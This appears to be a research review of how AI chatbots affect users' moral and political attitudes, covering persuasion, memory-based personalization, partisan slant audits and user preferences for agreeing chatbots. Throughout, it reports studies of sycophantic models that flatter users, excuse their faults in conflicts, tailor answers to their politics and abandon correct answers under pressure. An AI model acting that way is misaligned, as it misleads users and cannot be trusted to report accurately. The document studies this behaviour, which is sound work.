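The research on conspiracy theories gives some reason to think an AI could change the part of a moral attitude that depends on facts. Suppose Ruth opposes assisted dying because she believes that doctors often end lives without consent in countries where it is legal, and because she believes that killing is wrong even when the patient asks for it. A chatbot can check the first belief against medical records and studies. If the evidence is against it, Ruth has one fewer reason to oppose assisted dying, and she might move from 3 to 4 on the seven-point scale.

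No record could show that her second reason is false. If that reason is enough on its own to make her oppose assisted dying, she may stay at 3 even after accepting every fact the chatbot offers. The chatbot might still argue with her by asking whether she also objects when doctors turn off a ventilator at a patient's request, and what makes the two cases different. Philosophers change their minds over such questions, but the experiments on conspiracy theories did not test this kind of argument.

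The events in Teng's study allow both kinds of argument. Someone might judge the manager less harshly after learning that the relative had been ill, which is a new fact, or after deciding that loyalty to family matters more than they had thought. The ratings don't distinguish between these. To test whether an AI can change moral principles as well as factual beliefs, researchers could restrict one chatbot to facts and another to principles and comparisons between cases, much as Rathje's third experiment separated facts from validation.

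Moderation is also less clearly a good outcome for moral views than for belief in a false conspiracy theory, where believing less means being more accurate. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that disputes such as abortion often have no principled middle ground, because each side reasons coherently from different values. If one side is right, a person who moves to the midpoint may have moved away from the truth. The paper adds that someone whose rating goes from 7 to 4 after talking with an AI may have reconsidered, grown tired, or deferred to a partner that sounded authoritative, and the rating alone can't distinguish these.

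Follow-ups can rule out some of these explanations. A person who gave in out of fatigue would probably return to 7 within a few weeks, so an effect that lasts two months is unlikely to be due to fatigue alone. Deference is harder to rule out, because someone can go on believing what an authority told them. In the four experiments by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction it argued, as we would expect if they were deferring to it. But it can also be reasonable to trust a source that knows more, and an AI's knowledge is a better reason to trust it on the history of a plane crash than on whether killing is ever permissible.

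Hohnen-Ford and colleagues propose a prototype chatbot, CONSIDER, that presents a coherent opposing view to help users examine their own, not to move them to the middle. It draws on the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who argued that people should listen to opponents because the opponents may be right, may be partly right, or may be wrong in a way that helps others understand why. A user who stays at 7 but can now explain the best case against their view would count as a success, although a study that measured only extremity would record no change. The approach depends on people being willing to talk with the chatbot.

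## Does personalization make an assistant agree more?

Personalization often brings an assistant's answers closer to the user's views, but the size of the effect depends on the model and on what researchers measure. The effect was small in ChatGPT's answers about the 2026 midterm elections and large in some models' advice about personal conflicts.

Few users tell a chatbot their political or moral opinions, but an assistant that draws on earlier conversations can still favor the user's views when answering a neutral question.

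Personalization also interferes with Maria's check of arguing the other side in a new conversation. If the assistant has stored her earlier views, its reply may still reflect them, so she would have to turn memory off first.

### How an assistant learns about its user

The simplest source of personalization is the current conversation. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study of 16 million chatbot responses, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). The models' answers shifted to varying degrees when users said things like "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic".

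ChatGPT's memory carries information from past conversations into new ones even when users haven't asked it to remember anything, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a CITP Blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy.

A model can also infer a user's profile. It may guess the party of someone who asks about hunting licenses, church events and property taxes, even if they never name one. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had two models describe students' politics from two weeks of everyday conversations. The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Turning memory off doesn't remove every clue, because models often still have access to a user's full name and general location.

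Finally, users can deliberately tell an assistant their values. ChatGPT's custom instructions let people specify what it should consider in every conversation. A user could write that she is a Catholic who opposes abortion and wants advice consistent with her faith. This is the closest thing in ordinary use to a value-matched assistant, one adapted to share or reflect a particular user's values.

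Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, compared memory with custom instructions. They gave ChatGPT typical Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination, without naming a party, and then asked eight questions about other subjects. The answers followed the implied politics with both methods. The Republican persona's answers mentioned the economy and local matters more, and the Democratic persona's mentioned democracy and global matters more. The study was a qualitative comparison of three accounts, so it is better evidence that both methods affect the answers than of how strongly they do.

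Karadal and Keküllüoğlu stated opinions to ChatGPT up to ten times, and it saved nothing. When they instead discussed abortion and gave reasons, after eight messages it saved a note that began "Strongly supports abortion rights". If a user with such a note later developed doubts but didn't mention them, the assistant might keep tailoring its answers to her earlier, firmer view.

### Election answers with memory on and off

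The Princeton researchers tested personalization in people's own ChatGPT accounts. They recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, and asked them about their politics without sharing the answers with ChatGPT. Between October 31 and November 3, 2026, a browser extension sent each account the same questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered Senate candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and how to vote.

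Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer's slant from −3 (favors the Democratic side) to +3 (favors the Republican side), without information about whether memory was on. With memory on, answers moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party.

ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers also checked how much its slant varied without memory. The difference in slant between an answer with memory and one without was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the difference between two answers without memory. This shows that memory changed the slant, regardless of direction. The result is statistically stronger than the one about the user's own party.

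Both effects are small. CITP Blog reports that 0.12 standard deviations is roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale, so the shift toward the user's party was about 0.08 points. The average shift would be about the same if one answer in 12 moved a full point and the rest didn't change. If answers to Democrats and Republicans moved equally far in opposite directions, memory would move the two groups' answers about a sixth of a point further apart.

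The judges found that ChatGPT told people outright whom to vote for in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized, because the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

A change in emphasis may reflect a user's interests rather than an attempt to flatter their politics. If a user has often asked about hospital bills, an answer that begins with the candidates' health policies is relevant to them, but it may also favor the party with the more popular health policies. The audit doesn't distinguish this kind of relevance from political flattery, and a user who reads only one version of the answer can't tell them apart either.

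The analysis is preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quoted a November 10 version of it that reported significant differences in how answers were structured, including their use of government websites. The November 18 version no longer reports a substantial difference in sources.

### Personal advice after two weeks of conversation

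Jain and colleagues found much larger effects in advice about personal conflicts. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending it 90 messages on average. The researchers then gave five models ten everyday conflicts adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, all ones where readers had blamed the writer. They counted how often a model's answer did not suggest the user had done anything wrong.

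Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile, a short summary of the student based on that history.

| Model | Found no fault, without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
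| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

With a memory profile, Gemini's rate would rise from 30% to about 75%. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly under either condition, so personalization doesn't necessarily make a model more agreeable.

The increases seem to have little to do with how well a model understood the student. The full histories contained everything the profiles were based on, yet three of the models agreed far more when given the profiles. The researchers paired each profile with an instruction to personalize the answer, and suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. The models did not give significantly more agreeable advice to students whose personalities they described more accurately.

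Conversations that had nothing to do with the student could have a similar effect. When Jain and colleagues filled the context with unrelated exchanges about facts and writing tasks, agreement rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. Longer conversations alone may make some models more agreeable. The Llama figures are the least reliable, because Llama's answers turned into gibberish with 38% of the students' histories and the researchers left those out.

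Political answers followed a different pattern. Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain one possible government policy on each of ten issues, including abortion and immigration. Students rated how similar each explanation was to their own views on a four-point scale. Giving the models a student's history made no reliable difference to the ratings on average. But students rated the explanations about a quarter to half a point closer to their views when the model had described their politics very accurately than when it had declined to guess.

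The same students rated both the description and the explanations, so students who rated both generously could account for part of that link. Still, it makes sense that a model needs information about a user's politics to lean toward their views, but not to tell them they did nothing wrong.

The researchers created the students' memory profiles with a simple method rather than a commercial product's memory. The Princeton audit tested ChatGPT, but mostly with questions that gave it nothing to agree or disagree with. Neither study shows how often a commercial assistant with memory takes the user's side in a quarrel.

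### Simulated users and opposite conclusions

Two audits with simulated users seem to contradict each other. One found that chatbots shift toward the user's views, and the other found that chatbots shift the user's views toward the center.

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, with users simulated by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Each simulated user had one of five political identities, from right-wing populist to anti-establishment progressive, and a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety without naming their ideology.

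*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved toward the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They recommended different news sources to users with different politics and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. The effect was strongest for the most extreme users, and in some conversations the chatbots encouraged them to act on their views.

The convergence figure is hard to apply to ordinary use because the simulated users had instructions to persuade the chatbot, and to end the conversation only when they thought they had succeeded or never would. Most people who ask an assistant about vaccines don't keep arguing until it agrees.

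A chatbot may also agree with a user because the evidence supports the user's view, as it does the centrist character's belief that vaccines are broadly safe. Differences in the answers given to different users are better evidence of pandering, since a fact is as well established for a progressive as for a populist.

John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the *Financial Times*, argued more hopefully in spring 2026 that chatbots nudge people away from extreme positions and toward moderate, expert-aligned ones. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* reports that his analysis drew on the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and that all the major models showed this tendency.

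According to a critical article in UnHerd (2026), Burn-Murdoch made simulated users discuss political subjects with the main chatbots, and gave half of the users views based on survey data. Burn-Murdoch then averaged each user's first stated opinion with the chatbot's response, weighting the opinion at 80% and the response at 20%. Since the users stated opinions, the chatbots apparently had a chance to adapt to them.

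The averaging largely determines the result. Suppose a chatbot would give a neutral user an answer at 4 on a seven-point scale, but moves to 6 after a user at 7 argues with it. Bisbee and colleagues would count this as convergence toward the user. Burn-Murdoch's formula puts the user at 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 6, or 6.8, which counts as a move toward the center. The same conversation can therefore support opposite conclusions in the two audits.

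Under this formula, a user with strong views can become more extreme only if the chatbot's answer is more extreme than the user's, so two partners who both start at 5 stay at 5. But like-minded groups often move beyond their starting average. The formula leaves out this process, by which an agreeing assistant might make people more extreme.

UnHerd also objects to the 20% weight. Burn-Murdoch based it on research into how far chatbots can change people's opinions, but those chatbots had instructions to persuade. An ordinary assistant might move people less, and people don't all respond equally to the same argument. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, William Brady and Eli Finkel, who study political polarization, also dispute the hopeful conclusion.

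Burn-Murdoch's analysis suggests that a chatbot can shift toward an extreme user's view and still be more moderate than that user, or than the friends and websites the user would otherwise turn to. Measures of agreement can miss this. Testing whether the chatbot's answer then moderates the user would require an experiment with people.

### Have models become more agreeable over time?

Even if personalization has a small effect now, assistants could become more agreeable as companies compete for users. Conlon and Schwardmann looked for this trend by sending the 60 opening messages from their experiment, two for each decision, to 54 models from eight companies. They measured what share of the arguments in each model's first reply supported the leaning expressed in the message.

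Every model gave more supporting arguments than opposing ones. The first few models companies released were somewhat less one-sided than later ones. Since 2024, however, the share of supporting arguments had risen only slightly, and the rise could be due to chance. Even if the rise continued at the same rate, the models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment.

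This is fairly good evidence against a rapid rise in one-sided arguments from the models themselves. The measure is rough, since about a quarter of the replies contained no argument that the grader could assign to either side, and the researchers counted those as balanced. The messages also came with no memory or user profile. Jain's results for Gemini and Claude suggest that a company could make its product more agreeable by adding a memory profile, without changing the model's default behavior.

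| Audit | What the model had to adapt to | What researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | Real accounts with memory | Partisan slant | 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party |
| Jain and colleagues, advice | Students' histories or profiles | Whether the advice found any fault | Up to 45 points more agreement, but none in GPT 5.1 |
| Jain and colleagues, politics | Students' histories | Similarity to the student's views | Closer only when the model understood their politics |
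| Bisbee and colleagues | Simulated users who argued | Convergence toward the user's view | 60–90% of conversations |
| Burn-Murdoch | Simulated users' opinions | Average of user's and chatbot's positions | Toward the center |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | A leaning in one message | Share of supporting arguments | All models favored the user, with no clear rise since 2024 |

These results aren't directly comparable, because an answer can be slanted without endorsing anything, and advice can clear someone of blame without giving any arguments. Jain's figures therefore can't be used to calculate whether a memory profile would push an assistant's share of supporting arguments past roughly 80%, the level at which Conlon and Schwardmann's moderating effect should disappear.

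### From an assistant's answers to a user's attitudes

These audits all examined what assistants write, and none measured whether a real person's attitude became more extreme afterward. Jain and colleagues leave the effect on political beliefs to later research. An assistant can favor people's leanings and still bring their choices closer together, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

A small slant could have a larger effect if it recurs in hundreds of answers. Users may also find it harder to discount than praise, because they don't see the answer that someone with different politics would have received. However, eight weeks of deliberate covert argument hardly moved opinion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, so an unintended slant from memory might well have even less effect.

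To measure the effect on moral attitudes, researchers would need to give people an assistant matched to their moral values and compare their attitudes before and after. No published experiment appears to have done this. Kim and colleagues came close by matching a chatbot to people's party and opinion, but they did not ask about moral values. One chatbot in *Dialogues on Democracy* appealed to people's values, but it argued against their views, as did the one that Teng and colleagues used.

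Matching someone's values is also different from agreeing with their conclusions. Maria supports assisted dying because she thinks people should control their own lives. An assistant matched to this value might tell her that she is right and that the law should have fewer restrictions than she had thought. Or it might point out that a patient who feels like a burden to her family isn't choosing freely, and suggest stricter safeguards. Both answers appeal to the same value, but the first could move Maria from 5 to 6 on the seven-point scale, while the second could move her to 4.

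## Do people prefer the assistant that agrees with them?

People generally prefer an assistant that agrees with them to one that challenges them, but there is little evidence that they want more agreement than default chatbots already give. These preferences matter because researchers assign people a chatbot, while users choose their own. A chatbot that makes moral views more extreme or more moderate will have little overall effect if few people choose it or keep using it.

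Users' preferences also shape the assistants, because developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. A Korean blog post by Lee (2026), *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes two examples. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that people tended to pick answers that matched the user's opinion, and sometimes picked persuasive flattery over a correct answer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

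When asked, people say they want truthfulness from AI rather than agreement. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey of what people expect from AI, in which respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value.

### Agreement or an argument

In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people chose to talk with chatbots that agreed with them over ones that disagreed. They saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, even though the agreeing ones had instructions to affirm whatever the user believed. Someone who thinks a chatbot is unbiased has less reason to discount its arguments.

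Validation made these conversations enjoyable, but one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme. An assistant could in principle validate its users while giving them facts on both sides, and they might enjoy the conversation without their attitudes becoming more extreme.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels, participants also trusted the agreeing chatbot more and were more willing to return to it. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* reports that they trusted both its morals and its competence more, and rated its answers higher in quality. People who thought the chatbot was objective were more willing to return, and many participants described it as fair and honest. In a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026), Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have had little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because users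 prefer it and it keeps them engaged.

In both sets of experiments, though, the alternative to the agreeing chatbot was unattractive. Cheng's other chatbot condemned people, and few would go back to an adviser that did that. That people preferred the agreeing chatbot therefore doesn't show that they want flattery.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five preregistered studies, one of which included a neutral option. In that study, 500 US adults described a personal situation and had a short conversation about it with each of three versions of GPT-4o, without being told how they differed. One affirmed the user's views, one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and one pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning. When asked, 54.6% said they would most like to continue talking to the affirming version. The published test statistic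 implies that between 20% and 25% chose each of the other two.

People who chose the affirming version tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said that its advice was the most objective. Many people evidently value being challenged, but fewer want to keep talking to the chatbot that challenges them.

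The neutral version was less agreeable than a default chatbot. GPT-4o tends to validate users even without instructions, so the researchers added a second step that removed validating language from its answers. People weren't offered a default chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether they would have preferred the affirming version to one.

### Do people want more agreement than they already get?

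Conlon and Schwardmann made this comparison, and their participants slightly preferred the default chatbot. After each chat, participants rated how useful and how enjoyable it was from 1 to 5. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a future chat. They knew that the researchers would act on one of these choices for 1% of participants.

People rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower than the default one for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. On average, 65% of people wanted the same chatbot again. The share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance.

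These differences are tiny. If one person in 15 had rated usefulness one point lower, the average would have fallen by the same amount. The advantage of GPT-5.2 over the older GPT-4o was about three times as large. With 10,000 chats, the experiment would probably have detected even a small preference for extra agreement, but it found none.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation people like best. If so, people should rate an assistant lower when it agrees either less or more than a default chatbot does. Two other experiments included a default chatbot as well as versions that agreed less and versions that agreed more.

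In the first, Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a default one. According to Lee, people liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. People who talked with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking more fully. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on enjoyment and on how deeply people engaged with the problem. Feeling that they had learned more doesn't show that people made better decisions.

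In the second study, Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. Each person discussed three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a standard four-day workweek, and a ban on single-use plastics. The "objective" version was instructed to judge claims on their merits and disagree when appropriate, while remaining respectful. The default version had no special instructions, and the other two were mildly and strongly sycophantic. The researchers also tested each version on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept insisting on a wrong answer.

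| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Satisfaction compared with objective version (five-point scale) | Discussions that moved opinion away from neutral | Discussions that lowered confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | n/a | 19% | 14% |
| Default | 60% | +0.64 | 28% | 4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | +0.47 | 28% | 7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 9% | +0.52 | 26% | 10% |

People were least satisfied with the objective version, found it the least respectful, and trusted it less than the default version. The default version did not differ significantly from either sycophantic one on any of these ratings, even though the strongly sycophantic one changed nearly all of its correct answers under pressure in factual tests. Participants never saw those tests, so they weren't knowingly choosing a less accurate assistant. They may have disliked the objective version's tone more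 than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both.

In a separate study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on two complaint emails they had written. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. An agreeable assistant may do users little harm on an easy task like this.

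Together, these experiments suggest that approval rises steeply from a challenging assistant to a default one and then levels off. In Naveed and Fain's study, satisfaction on a five-point scale was 0.64 points higher with the default version than with the objective one. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, adding agreement to a default chatbot lowered ratings by less than 0.1 points, also on five-point scales. That drop is too small to call the pattern a peak. The two smaller experiments, with about 50 and 146 people per chatbot, could easily have missed a drop of that size.

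Where approval levels off may depend on what people want from the conversation. Most of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were making decisions about real money, so they had a reason to value a chatbot that pointed out a mistake. Someone who has just fallen out with a friend may mainly want to feel understood and might welcome more validation than a default chatbot gives.

### Three weeks with the same assistant

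In the longest of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people showed no sign over three weeks of tiring of a chatbot that always agreed with them. They talked with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot 12 times, for at least seven turns each time. From a list of 16 subjects, they picked ones where they had done or were considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

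People consistently felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice with the affirming version than with the neutral one. Their sense of being understood also grew faster, even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions.

After each session, participants reported how certain they were of their perspective, but the study did not measure how extreme their attitudes were. People who used the affirming version were more certain than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. Certainty stayed flat or declined slightly over the three weeks. The affirming and neutral groups also did not differ significantly in intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong.

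This is some evidence against the idea that people become more certain with each agreeing conversation. But participants could discuss a new subject every time, so the ratings don't track one view across 12 conversations. Someone who asked about the same moral question every evening might respond differently. A comparison group that used no AI completed only the first and last surveys, so the study also can't show whether talking with a chatbot of any kind raised certainty.

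In a further experiment with 1,099 people, the researchers found that one conversation with an affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or take that person's perspective less well, than a conversation with a neutral chatbot did. The much larger effects Cheng found on how people judged their own behavior may therefore be due in good part to the chatbot that blamed them, although the two experiments asked different questions.

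Affirmation made people less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. After three weeks, satisfaction averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale in the affirming group and 5.70 in the neutral group, though the affirming group did not spend less time with others. In another of the five studies, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an affirming or neutral chatbot. Those who used the affirming one felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough.

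### Choosing a partner for moral questions

These results are stronger evidence that people will avoid an assistant that argues with them on moral topics than that they will look for an unusually agreeable one. Rathje's participants preferred the agreeing chatbots when discussing subjects such as abortion and gun control. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026) describes University of Michigan research in which people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues.

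The reaction may be strongest among people with strong moral convictions, who tend to think their position holds for everyone. Maria might enjoy an argument about films with an assistant but stop using it if it kept telling her that assisted dying was wrong. This is a prediction, because none of these experiments reports preferences separately for people who saw the issue as a matter of right and wrong.

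People may also bring fewer moral questions to an assistant. Before most decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted to chat about that decision or save the chat for a later one. Participants chose to chat more often about decisions with a correct answer and less often about moral ones. Those moral decisions mostly involved a few dollars, though, and someone facing a painful choice about a dying parent might want more help.

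If people are content with how much a default chatbot agrees with them, its effects matter more than those of a chatbot told to flatter. That is fairly reassuring, because the default chatbot did not make political attitudes significantly more extreme in Rathje's experiment, and it moderated choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's. But the same preference is a problem for anyone who wants to build an assistant that tests people's moral views, because users may rate it poorly and switch to another.

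None of these studies let people choose between an agreeing and a challenging partner and then measured how their attitudes changed. The study in which 500 people chose among three versions of GPT-4o ended after they chose and explained why. Conlon and Schwardmann carried out the choices of only 1% of their 1,510 participants, or about 15 people.

Whether people choose an agreeing chatbot or are assigned one could make a large difference to the result. Suppose the chatbot raises extremity by 0.4 points among people who would choose it and has no effect on anyone else. If half of all people would choose it, an experiment that assigns it at random will find an average rise of 0.2 points, half the effect on its real users. An experiment could also overstate the effect. If the people who choose the chatbot already hold their views as strongly as the scale allows, their scores can't rise, and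 any rise in the experiment will come from people who would not have chosen it.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested a related choice. They recorded whether people wanted to chat with a chatbot about a decision, then randomly assigned them to have a chat or not. Chatting brought opposing sides together at least as much among people who wanted a chat as among those who didn't. Because the choice was whether to consult an assistant at all, the results don't show who would choose one that agrees with them.
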